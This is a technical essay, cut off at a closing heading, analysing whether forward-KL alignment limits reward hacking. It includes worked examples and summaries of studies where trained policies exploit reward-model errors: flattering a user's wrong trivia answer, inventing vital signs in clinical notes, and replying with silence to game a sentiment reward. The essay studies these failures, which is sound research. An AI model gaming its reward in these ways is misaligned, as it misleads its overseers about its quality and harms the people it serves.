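# Whether mass-covering alignment objectives resist reward hacking or preserve harmful tails

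## The reward-tilted distribution and two ways of fitting it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and answers by drawing one response from that distribution. Aligning the model means raising the probability of the responses people want and lowering the probability of the others. People cannot score millions of responses by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human judgments and use it to score the rest. Its scores only approximate the true reward, which is what people actually want. Training the language model hard against the reward model can cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while the true reward stays flat or falls.

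A language model can be trained to maximize the expected score or to fit a target distribution built from the scores. These approaches overlap, because the usual form of reward maximization already fits the model to a target distribution. The overlap makes it hard to judge a dispute framed as maximizing versus fitting. Some researchers expect fitting to limit reward hacking, and others worry that a fitted model keeps some probability on unsafe responses that the original model could produce.

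### The target

Call the model before alignment the base model, π_ref, and the model in training the policy, π_θ. (The "base model" in this sense has often had some supervised fine-tuning already.) Write r(y) for the reward model's score of a response y, and let β be a positive number that sets how firmly training holds the policy to the base model. The reward-tilted distribution is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

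where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one for the given prompt. In words: take each response's base probability, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and renormalize. Suppose the base model has only three responses to offer.

| Response | Score | Base model | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 70% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Good | 1 | 25% | 39% | 8.4% |
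| Excellent | 2 | 5% | 21% | 91.2% |

A large β barely changes the base model, and a small β lets the reward dominate. None of the three reaches zero at any positive β.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to work on information projection from the 1960s and 1970s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes up this interpretation, under which a strong penalty means a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking a learned scorer's reward as close to absolute truth.

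### Penalized maximization is a fit

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. To see what the objective does, expand the divergence from the policy to the tilted distribution, substituting the definition of π*:

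KL(π‖π*) = E_π[log π − log π_ref − r/β + log Z] = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Since log Z does not depend on the policy, increasing the left side is equivalent to decreasing KL(π‖π*). *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this equivalence, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states it for any restricted set of policies. The restricted case matters because no real network can represent every distribution.

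In the three-response example, the value of concentrating on one response depends strongly on β. A policy that always gives the excellent response has an average score of 2. At β = 1, the penalty of log 20, about 3, lowers this to −1, which is worse than the untouched base model's 0.35. At β = 0.25, the same policy reaches 1.25 after the penalty, close to the best achievable value of 1.27. With a weak penalty, then, near-total concentration on one response is almost optimal and can occur without any fault in the training algorithm. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues more generally that under common settings the objective itself causes the loss of diversity.

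Without a penalty, there is no tilted distribution to fit. The optimum puts all the probability on the top-scoring response or responses, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that it would do so even if the reward were perfect.

"Fit versus maximize" conflates three choices: how strong the penalty is, whether training minimizes forward or reverse KL, and where the training responses come from.

FlowRL shows how easily the two ways of fitting are confused. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a move from maximizing rewards to matching their distribution, and reports average gains on mathematics benchmarks of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. But the method starts from the reverse direction, KL(policy‖target), where the target is the base model reweighted by exponentiated reward. The identity above has the same direction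 and the same kind of target. FlowRL's loss also divides log-probabilities by the length of the response, which makes the implied tilt steeper for longer answers. The gains could come from any of several changes, but not from a switch to the mass-covering direction, because FlowRL does not make one. Its successor, *GFlowRL* (2026), also uses the reverse direction.

Penalty strength is the choice most likely to spoil a comparison. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that several 2026 recipes, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty that keeps the model close to the base model. He attributes this partly to automatically checkable rewards being much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models. The penalty matters more with a learned reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the reward after alignment departs further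 from the ideal as the reward error grows and as the penalty shrinks. Comparing a "matching" method at a moderate β with a "maximizing" one at β = 0 may therefore reveal little about matching.

### Forward and reverse KL

The divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how badly a policy fits π*:

reverse KL = KL(π_θ‖π*), an average over the policy's own responses

forward KL = KL(π*‖π_θ), an average over the target's responses

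Suppose the target π* gives 1% of its probability to a group of good responses, and the policy gives that group one part in a million but otherwise matches the target's proportions. Forward KL is then 0.082 and reverse KL is 0.010. If the target instead gives the group one part in a million and the policy gives it 1%, the two values swap. In both cases, as the one-in-a-million probability approaches zero, the larger divergence grows without limit while the smaller one stays at 0.010.

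Forward KL is called mass-covering because it heavily penalises missing something the target favours, but only lightly penalises putting a little probability where the target has almost none. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because its penalties are the other way round, so it tends to concentrate on one or a few regions of high target probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, overstates this when it describes reverse KL as letting a policy collapse to a single mode "without penalty". A policy that collapses onto one response incurs a penalty equal to the negative log of that response's share of the target. For the excellent response in the example, this penalty is 1.55 at β = 1 and 0.09 at β = 0.25, so the mode-seeking tendency also depends on β.

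If the policy can represent π* exactly, both directions of the divergence have the same optimum, π*, where both are zero. When the policy cannot represent π*, which is often the case, their optima differ. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) cites an earlier proof that models which write one token at a time cannot represent every distribution that a base model and a reward can jointly define.

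Dymetman built a case small enough to compute exactly. The responses are the 27 sequences of three tokens drawn from a three-token vocabulary, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. About 35% of the base model's output is valid. The policy can look back only one token, so it cannot learn the rule. Penalized reward maximization at β = 0.1, a reverse-KL fit, reached almost perfect validity by putting 97% of its probability on a single sequence. Dymetman also computed the best forward-KL fit to the limiting target, which is the base model restricted to valid sequences. That policy kept its coverage, but only about 39% of its output was valid, even though the target contained no invalid sequences.

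How far this carries over to large models is an empirical question. They are far more flexible than a model that conditions only on the previous token, and Lambert notes that the textbook intuition about mode-seeking assumes a policy with a single peak, which language models do not have. Even when the two objectives share an optimum, training may not reach it. Dymetman let the policy condition on both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the target, but gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when β was small.

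### Where the training responses come from

Forward KL is hard to use in practice because it averages over responses from π*, which nobody can sample from directly. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) got around this in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, which brought distribution matching to the control of pretrained language models. They wanted to impose conditions on a model's output as a whole, for instance that every text be about sports and half of the texts mention a female character. No score for individual texts can express the second condition. They first defined the distribution that meets the conditions while staying as close as possible to the original model, and then fitted a policy to it by forward KL. They drew the training texts from a model they could sample and weighted each text by how much more likely it was under the target than under that model.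 Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues later described reward maximization and distribution matching as two paradigms and showed that penalized reward maximization is a form of distribution matching. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that distribution matching is strictly more general.

A softmax matching loss applies the same idea to a handful of responses at a time. Draw K responses y_1, …, y_K to a prompt from the base model and compute

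w_i = exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β)

q_i = ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j, where ρ_i = π_θ(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)

loss = −Σ_i w_i · log q_i

The weights w_i are the target shares of each response within the group, set by the rewards, and the q_i are the shares implied by how far the policy has moved from the base model. The loss is the cross-entropy between them. Ji and colleagues prove that its gradient approaches the forward KL gradient as K grows. Roughly, responses drawn from the base model and weighted by exp(r/β) act as a sample from π*. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss from contrastive learning and shows that, with unlimited model capacity, its optimum is the tilted distribution for any K above one.

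Set K = 2, give the preferred response a weight of 1 and the other 0, and raise each ratio ρ to the power β. The loss becomes

−log σ(β · log ρ_preferred − β · log ρ_rejected)

with σ the logistic function. This is the loss of DPO, the widely used method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for training on human preferences without reinforcement learning.

Soft and hard labels give similar losses, but they differ in how far they push the ratios apart. For two responses with scores 0 and 2 at β = 1, the soft weights are 12% and 88%, and the loss is lowest when the higher-scored response's ratio is about 7.4 times the other's. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, unless annotators sometimes disagree about the pair. The DPO paper leaves open how reward over-optimization would show up in its method. Both losses also constrain only how the sampled responses'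 ratios compare with each other. Chen and colleagues observe that the probability of even the preferred response can drop during training. The lost probability may go to responses that nobody sampled or scored.

In practice, forward KL is usually minimized on responses from a fixed source, and reverse KL on responses sampled from the current policy (on-policy sampling). With weighting, either objective can use the other source. Ji and colleagues minimize reverse KL on responses from the base model, and the forward-KL gradient of Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues can use the policy's own samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates forward KL within small groups of on-policy responses. That loss can only spread probability among responses the policy still produces, so it does not help recover a good response that has dropped out of the samples. The source of the responses may also matter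 independently of the KL direction. Lambert cites experiments in which on-policy data alone accounted for reinforcement learning's tendency to stay near the base model.

### The hope and the worry

Mass-covering objectives might resist reward hacking because, at a fixed β, the target gives every response a definite probability, set by its base probability and its score. An overrated response, one that the reward model scores well above its true reward, can rise only to that probability, and a mass-covering objective heavily penalizes a policy that neglects the rest of the target to favor it. Zhu and colleagues write that reward maximizers "over-optimize dominant reward signals"; a policy that has to cover the whole target should do this less. Part of this protection comes from β and would also exist under reverse KL. It is unclear how much forward KL adds.

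The reward-tilted target gives positive probability to every response that the base model does, so a low score shrinks the unsafe tail, the small total probability of unsafe responses to a prompt, without removing it. Forward KL only lightly penalizes a policy for exceeding the target's probability on these responses, so the worry is that a policy that cannot match the target will put excess probability there. Ji and colleagues saw something similar when a DPO-trained policy overestimated the long tail of the model it started from. They measured the quality of the fit rather than safety, and a long tail is mostly harmless text. But a deployed model answers so many prompts that even rare unsafe responses will turn up.

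## What the exact target does to overrated and unsafe responses

If training succeeds completely, the policy equals π*, no matter which KL direction or other loss targets it. Any reward hacking or unsafe output that remains comes from the base model's probabilities, the reward model's scores and β, which together define π*.

### One ratio for both problems

Take the definition of π* for one response, a, and divide it by the same definition for another response, b, to the same prompt. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

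π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

For a fixed β, the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the exact target depends only on their base probabilities and the gap between their scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Halving β squares the exponential factor in this ratio.

Suppose the base model responds to a prompt with an ordinary response 98.9% of the time, an overrated one 0.1% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, +3 and −3, while their true rewards are 0, −1 and −3. Its score is therefore correct for the unsafe response but 4 points too high for the overrated one.

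| β | Ordinary | Overrated | Unsafe | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% | −0.031 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 0.27% | 0.37% | −0.014 |
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.05% | −0.021 |
| 0.5 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 0.002% | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.000002% | −0.96 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.3 shrinks the unsafe response's share by a factor of about 25,000 and multiplies the overrated response's share by 48. A developer who can adjust only β has to trade one problem against the other. In this example the best setting is fairly mild, near β = 1.75, where the gain from suppressing the unsafe response balances the loss from promoting the overrated one.

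The overrated response becomes more likely than the ordinary one when β falls below 3/log(989), or about 0.43. In general, this threshold is the score gap divided by the logarithm of the base-probability ratio. Because of the logarithm, rarity gives only weak protection. At the same β, an overrated response that starts out a million times less likely than the ordinary one needs only twice the score gap to overtake it as one that starts out a thousand times less likely.

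The trade also assumes that the reward model scores the unsafe response below the ordinary one. If both score 0, the ratio between them stays at 0.01/0.989 for every β. The unsafe share is still 0.98% at β = 1. It drops to 0.04% at β = 0.3, but only because the overrated response takes probability from both of the others. Without an overrated response, it would stay at 1% however low developers set β. GX-Chen et al. describe a loss of diversity that arises partly in this way, since equal scores preserve the base ratios while small differences in score become very large differences in probability.

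The problem is worse when the unsafe response is also the overrated one, because lowering β then makes it more likely. In that case, the concerns about harmful tails and reward hacking are the same.

### Errors that base samples hardly show

A developer can check for such a response in advance by sampling from the base model, asking experts to label the samples, and comparing the labels with the scores. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) presents a stylized model in which this check is falsely reassuring.

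Their model has one good output, with a true reward of 0, and K bad ones, each with a true reward of −1. The reward model, in their case a language model acting as a judge, scores the good output 0 and each bad one +γ. The base model produces bad outputs with total probability ε, spread evenly among them. On samples from the base model, the judge's average error is ε(1 + γ) and its mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)². Both shrink with ε, so a judge that rarely makes mistakes can look accurate even when those mistakes are large.

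The ratio formula gives the odds of a bad output under the target as

[ε/(1 − ε)] · exp(γ/β)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the judge's average error on base samples is only 0.02. Yet bad outputs make up 2.7% of the target at β = 1, half of it at β = 0.22 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. (Dandapanthula and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity, so their optimization pressure of 4 is a β of 0.25.)

Labeling samples from the base model fixes this slowly. Suppose developers correct the scores of only the outputs they label. With K = 100 bad outputs, each one appears once in 10,000 base samples. If the developers have found and corrected 99 of them, the target at β = 0.1 still puts 69% of its probability on the one they missed. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that any method of choosing outputs to label needs on the order of K log K labels to succeed in this model, and that sampling from the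 base model needs about 1/ε times as many. They propose a better source of samples, which they call envelope sampling. The correction rule is pessimistic, since retraining a real reward model on one bad output would often improve its scores for similar ones. But the generalization has to be nearly complete, because the target still multiplies the probability of any missed output by the full exponential factor.

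The researchers also ran a test in which they could compute the target exactly. A Qwen3.8-27B model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The researchers restricted its output to the correct answer and the user's answer, read both probabilities off the model, and reweighted them in closed form using scores from a judge prompted to reward agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and the target at β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time. The test used no optimizer, so neither a collapse in training nor the choice of KL direction can explain the increase. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the base model left the error above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and so were of little use for correcting it. The result confirms that the arithmetic works on a real model's probabilities, but because the researchers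 planted the judge's fault, it doesn't show how often real reward models have one like it.

In a more realistic experiment with actual training, a small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and another model scored them for completeness. The scorer overrated notes with invented vital signs, which were rare in the base model's output. A stronger model revised the scoring rubric using eight labeled notes from the base model, and the note-writer was then trained with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. The completeness score also rose, but quality as rated by a third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. This is the pattern the stylized model predicts, although the trained policy only approximates the target and the quality ratings come from a language model instead of physicians.

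### How reward error and β combine

Write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error, r = r_true + e. The exponential then splits into two factors, and the target for the faulty score becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_true(y) · exp(e(y)/β)

where π_true is the distribution that the same base model and β would give with a perfect reward. The faulty target is the ideal target, tilted a second time toward whatever the reward model overrates.

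In the three-response example, the overrated response has an error of 4, so the second tilt multiplies its odds relative to the ordinary response by 55 at β = 1 and by about 620,000 at β = 0.3.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the resulting loss of true reward in closed form. In terms of the ideal target, the formula is

loss = −Cov(r_true, w), where w = exp(e/β) / E[exp(e/β)]

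with the covariance and the expectation both taken over responses drawn from π_true. An error that is the same for every response has no effect, because w is then 1 everywhere. Random errors unrelated to quality do little harm on average. The loss comes from errors that favor responses with a low true reward, and the smaller β is, the more a few large errors dominate w.

The paper describes the gap between ideal and actual alignment as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. That is true of the weights, but the loss in true reward cannot exceed that reward's range. In the example, the faulty target's average true reward never falls below −1 for any β ≤ 0.3, because almost all the probability is already on the overrated response at β = 0.3.

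A second result bounds the loss using the reward model's root-mean-square error on base samples, which developers could estimate. But the bound multiplies this error by a constant that in the worst case reaches exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. For scores up to 3, the constant is about 400 at β = 1 and 1.6 billion at β = 0.3. A low measured error on base samples therefore guarantees practically nothing when β is small, which agrees with the stylized model.

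The paper's experiments compared the scores that different methods reached for a given divergence from the base model, but did not test reward hacking. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of what the exact target would achieve. A trained policy may therefore hack less than its target because it never reaches that target, or it may hack in a different way.

### A sampler that comes close to the target

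Sampling methods can get nearer to π* without any training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that draws the number of responses from a Poisson distribution and adds one so that there is always a response to return. The paper proves a formula for the variant's distribution and compares it numerically with the exact tilt. For the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the base model exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), so the two are interchangeable for practical purposes.

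The comparison holds only if the scores of base responses are uniformly distributed, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* also points out. Khalaf and colleagues meet this condition by replacing each score with its percentile among base responses, which preserves the ranking but changes the target. The top-ranked response may have a much higher raw score than the runner-up but only a slightly higher percentile. With percentile scores, the top 0.1% of responses receive half of the target's probability only when β drops to about 0.0014. In the three-response example, which used raw scores, the same happened near 0.43. As β falls, a target built on percentiles therefore shifts probability to many merely good responses before concentrating it on an extreme one.

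As β falls, the exact tilt eventually favors overrated responses. In a toy example, Khalaf and colleagues let percentile scores run from 0 to 1 and made the true reward rise with the score up to about the 92nd percentile, then fall to zero at the top. Under the exact tilt, the average true reward rises from 0.19 for the base model to a peak of about 0.67 near β = 0.07, then falls to 0.27 at β = 0.01, even though the average score rises throughout.

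They found the same rise and fall with language models. In one experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers treated a reward model's scores as the true reward, then corrupted the scores used for selection so that, among the top responses only, better summaries scored lower. As the number of samples grew, the true reward eventually fell under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. In a second experiment, the errors came from training instead. The researchers trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on preferences generated by a larger one that stood in for human judgment, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. With some of these small models, the true reward again rose and then fell. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the unmodified base model did best.

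The true reward does not have to decline, even though Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". The theorem allows four patterns as optimization gets stronger: the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which one occurs depends on how the true reward changes with the score at the bottom and top of the range. Hacking in their sense occurs only when the reward model is informative about poor responses and misleading about the best-scoring ones.

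The theorem claims that the average true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but a simple case contradicts this, so even four patterns may be too few. Let the true reward be 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for those above the 99th, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward is 0.41 for the base model. Under the exact tilt, it is 0.58 at β = 1/3, 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.63 at β = 0.01, so it rises, falls and rises again. The four patterns do cover every case in which the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score increases. The paper's tuning method looks for a single peak, but a reward model with scattered errors may produce several.

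The exact target is still less exploitable than plain maximization. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) introduced QAlign, which samples from the target when the model is answering, without retraining it. QAlign consistently outperformed best-of-n and other baselines, including DPO-tuned models given the same computing budget at test time. This is likely because best-of-n uses extra computation to move further from the base model, whereas a sampler with a fixed β uses it to approximate the same distribution more closely, so its exposure to reward errors stops growing. Under the percentile assumption, best-of-n diverges from the base model by log n − 1 + 1/n nats. Each additional sample in effect lowers β, and going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the divergence from 1.8 to 5.9 nats.

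### Errors with heavy tails

Every score so far has been modest, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), studied what happens when the reward model's errors can be enormous. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Their central theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

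To construct the second distribution, the proof raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of scores on the same side of t. Since each score above the threshold is at least t, the average rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

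Suppose the original scores average zero, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and we want to raise the average by 10 by making scores above t more common. With t = 1,000, one score in 100 must exceed t, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, one score in 100,000 must exceed t, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats however large t was.

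A language model policy can therefore behave exactly like the base model nearly all the time, very rarely give a wildly overrated response, and get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward has a light tail, such a policy's true reward approaches a value no better than the base model's. Anyone inspecting a modest number of its responses would probably see nothing unusual.

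The theorem also implies that the target itself may not exist. The constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over base responses. If the reward has a heavy tail, that average is infinite at every β, so there is no reward-tilted distribution to fit with either forward or reverse KL. Real models have a limited response length and therefore finitely many responses, so Z is always finite. But a few extreme scores could still make up nearly all of it.

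Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way, using one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Scores for random strings of tokens also looked light-tailed for the Pythia model and were ambiguous for Starling. Since random sampling rarely reaches an extreme, they also searched for strings with high Starling scores using a method developed for attacking language models. The best string beat the Llama model's average by only about 1.9 points and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model while raising the average score by about 0.02. This is reassuring, but they could search only a small fraction of the possible strings. Two reward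 models of that size are also weak evidence about the scores used to train agents on open-ended tasks, where a reward tied to money or some other real-world outcome might well have a heavy tail.

Heavy-tailed errors make reward hacking easier, but light-tailed errors can also cause it when they depend on the true reward. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under π* grows without bound as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice and give an example where the guarantee fails without it. In their example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The reward model is then right on average at every level of quality, and exactly right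 about the best responses. Yet among responses that score above a threshold, the average true reward goes to zero as the threshold rises, because nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

### Where the small probabilities come from

A response to which the base model gives zero probability stays at zero in π*, whatever its score. But there is a principled reason to expect that base models give even the worst responses some probability. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model trained to imitate people who can be trusted never to take certain harmful actions. It argues that keeping the policy close to this model does not keep it close to those people.

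Training a model to imitate people makes KL(people‖model) small. This is a forward KL, which penalizes a model only slightly for putting a little probability on things people never do. If a model gives probability 0.001 to an action people never take, but otherwise matches them, the forward KL is about 0.001, so the imitation looks nearly perfect. A policy identical to this model has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from people, KL(policy‖people), is infinite. The unsafe tail that worries critics of mass-covering alignment therefore already comes from mass-covering in the imitation stage, before alignment.

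Reward optimization can then amplify undesirable responses that imitation left in the base model. If the base model gives a response probability p, making that response certain requires a KL divergence of −log p nats from the base model. A limit of 10 nats allows this for any response with a base probability above about one in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats for any above about one in 485 million. Optimization can make the policy routinely produce a response in that range if the response is sufficiently overrated.

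Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever maximizes the reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. After the event, the imitator therefore gives at least about that share of its probability to reward-maximizing behavior, so a policy can switch to such behavior for a one-time penalty of roughly Δ bits. Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe.

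More training data helps very little here. It can only shrink the set of simple events that have never happened, and the complexity of the simplest event left in that set grows with the amount of data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that started from the Mixtral base model and played a teacher in conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a small sentiment classifier. Each policy had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base model per conversation, instead of a penalty with a fixed β. (The best policy under a fixed budget is also a reward-tilted distribution, for some β.) An empty reply from the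 student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The policies with 20 nats learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. They used much of the budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the base model itself assigned high probability to silence, so continuing it added little divergence.

GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of transcript comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%. Making the conversations longer with the same total budget did not reduce the behavior. The researchers point out that a teacher surely keeps answering a student with silence in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations, so even the 10-nat policy had probably moved further from the human data than from the base model, which imitates that data.

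The experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing the reward. A teacher's silence is also far from dangerous behavior. The experiment does show that a budget of less than a tenth of a nat per token over 256 tokens, which looks strict, was enough to turn a rare behavior of the base model into the policy's usual one.

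## Whether mass-covering fits limit exploitation of reward-model errors

The direction of KL makes no difference if the policy matches the target exactly, so mass-covering can limit reward hacking only when the policy falls short of the target. Such a policy must underweight part of the target, and reverse KL penalizes it only modestly for covering one region and neglecting the rest. The reward model's errors affect which region is largest, so the policy may concentrate on one that is large only because of those errors. Forward KL penalizes this neglect heavily, so a policy fitted that way has to keep producing the good responses along with the overrated ones.

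### A choice among three policies

Suppose that every response to a prompt is good, overrated or junk, and that the network can represent only three policies. One narrow policy gives 98% of its probability to good responses, and another gives 98% to overrated responses. The third policy is broad, with 40% good, 30% overrated and 30% junk. Target A is 60% good, 39% overrated and 1% junk, and target B is 39% good, 60% overrated and 1% junk. The lowest divergence in each column is in bold.

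| Policy (good / overrated / junk) | Reverse KL, target A | Reverse KL, target B | Forward KL, target A | Forward KL, target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | **0.44** | 0.86 | 1.13 | 2.10 |
| 1% / 98% / 1% | 0.86 | **0.44** | 2.10 | 1.13 |
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 0.78 | 0.82 | **0.31** | **0.37** |

Reverse KL selects the good policy for target A and the overrated one for target B. A small scoring error can cause this switch, because raising the overrated response's score by 0.86β turns A into B. At β = 0.1, that is less than 0.09 points. Forward KL selects the broad policy for both targets. This holds the overrated share at 30%, less than in either target, but it also produces 30% junk, compared with 1% in both targets.

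Whether the broad policy is the better choice depends on how bad the hack is. Suppose a good response is worth 1, junk 0 and an overrated response −h, and the two targets are equally likely. The reverse-KL choices then average 0.495 − 0.495h and the broad policy 0.4 − 0.3h, so the broad policy does better once h exceeds about 0.49. This advantage shrinks if junk is also harmful. With h = 1, it disappears when a junk response does about a third as much harm as an overrated one.

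The 30% cap comes from the set of policies being compared and holds only for moderate targets. With junk fixed at 1%, minimizing forward KL selects the broad policy when the target assigns the overrated response a probability between about 20% and 76%. Above that range, it selects the policy that puts 98% on the overrated response, as reverse KL does. In the previous section's example, lowering β to 0.3 raised the overrated response's target probability to 95.7%, well above the 76% threshold.

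Forward KL also barely penalizes responses that the policy produces but the target makes very unlikely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this with a bell curve as the base distribution and a policy that moves 5% of its probability to a second peak six standard deviations away. With the rest of the policy shifted slightly, adding the peak raises the forward KL, KL(base‖policy), from 0.043 to 0.094 and the reverse KL, KL(policy‖base), from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving the peak further out barely changes the forward KL, but the reverse KL grows with the square of the distance. The example compares the policy with a base distribution, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward-tilted target.

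### Hacks that never turn up in the samples

Any resistance to hacking that mass-covering fits show may come from their training data rather than their objective. Many of them train on responses from the base model, and a policy can hardly learn to exploit reward-model errors on responses that never appear in its training data.

If an overrated response has a base probability of 0.001 and scores 3 points above everything else, the exact target at β = 0.5 gives it a probability of 29%. It appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight responses drawn from the base model. If training raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its softmax weight within its group, a fully flexible policy learns to give each response its average weight across groups. The overrated response has no weight in groups where it doesn't appear, so its probability ends up at 0.8%.

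This policy hacks far less than its target because it was fitted using too few samples to estimate forward KL. The direction of the KL divergence is not the reason, since an exact forward-KL fit would also reach 29%. Further fits can test this by using the same estimate of forward KL but drawing each new group of samples from the current policy and correcting the weights for the change of source. The overrated response's probability then rises from 0.8% after the first fit to 5%, 19% and 27% after the next three, approaching 29%.

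The ratio-based matching loss that Chen and colleagues derived has no such ceiling, because with unlimited data its optimum is the exact target even for small groups. Its protection therefore depends on the amount of data. Across 10,000 prompts with eight base samples each, a hack that occurs in one in a thousand samples turns up in about 80 groups. That may be enough for the network to learn the hack if it is a general one, such as flattering the user, that carries over to other prompts. A one-in-a-million hack has about an 8% chance of turning up at all.

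A reward model is no more accurate when outputs that exploit its errors are rare. A developer could fit a policy to base samples, see no hacking, and wrongly conclude that the reward model is safe to optimize harder. Labels on base samples gave similar false reassurance in the stylized model of Dandapanthula and colleagues.

Theory also suggests that how well the data cover the possible models matters at least as much as the direction of the loss. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) bounds the forward-KL error of several alignment methods. One method that uses a learned reward model has a better bound than methods that learn the policy from response pairs, even though it minimizes reverse KL. This method uses the pairs only to fit the reward model, so its bound depends on how well the data cover the possible reward models instead of the possible policies. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors could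 rank differently.

### What the matching methods measured

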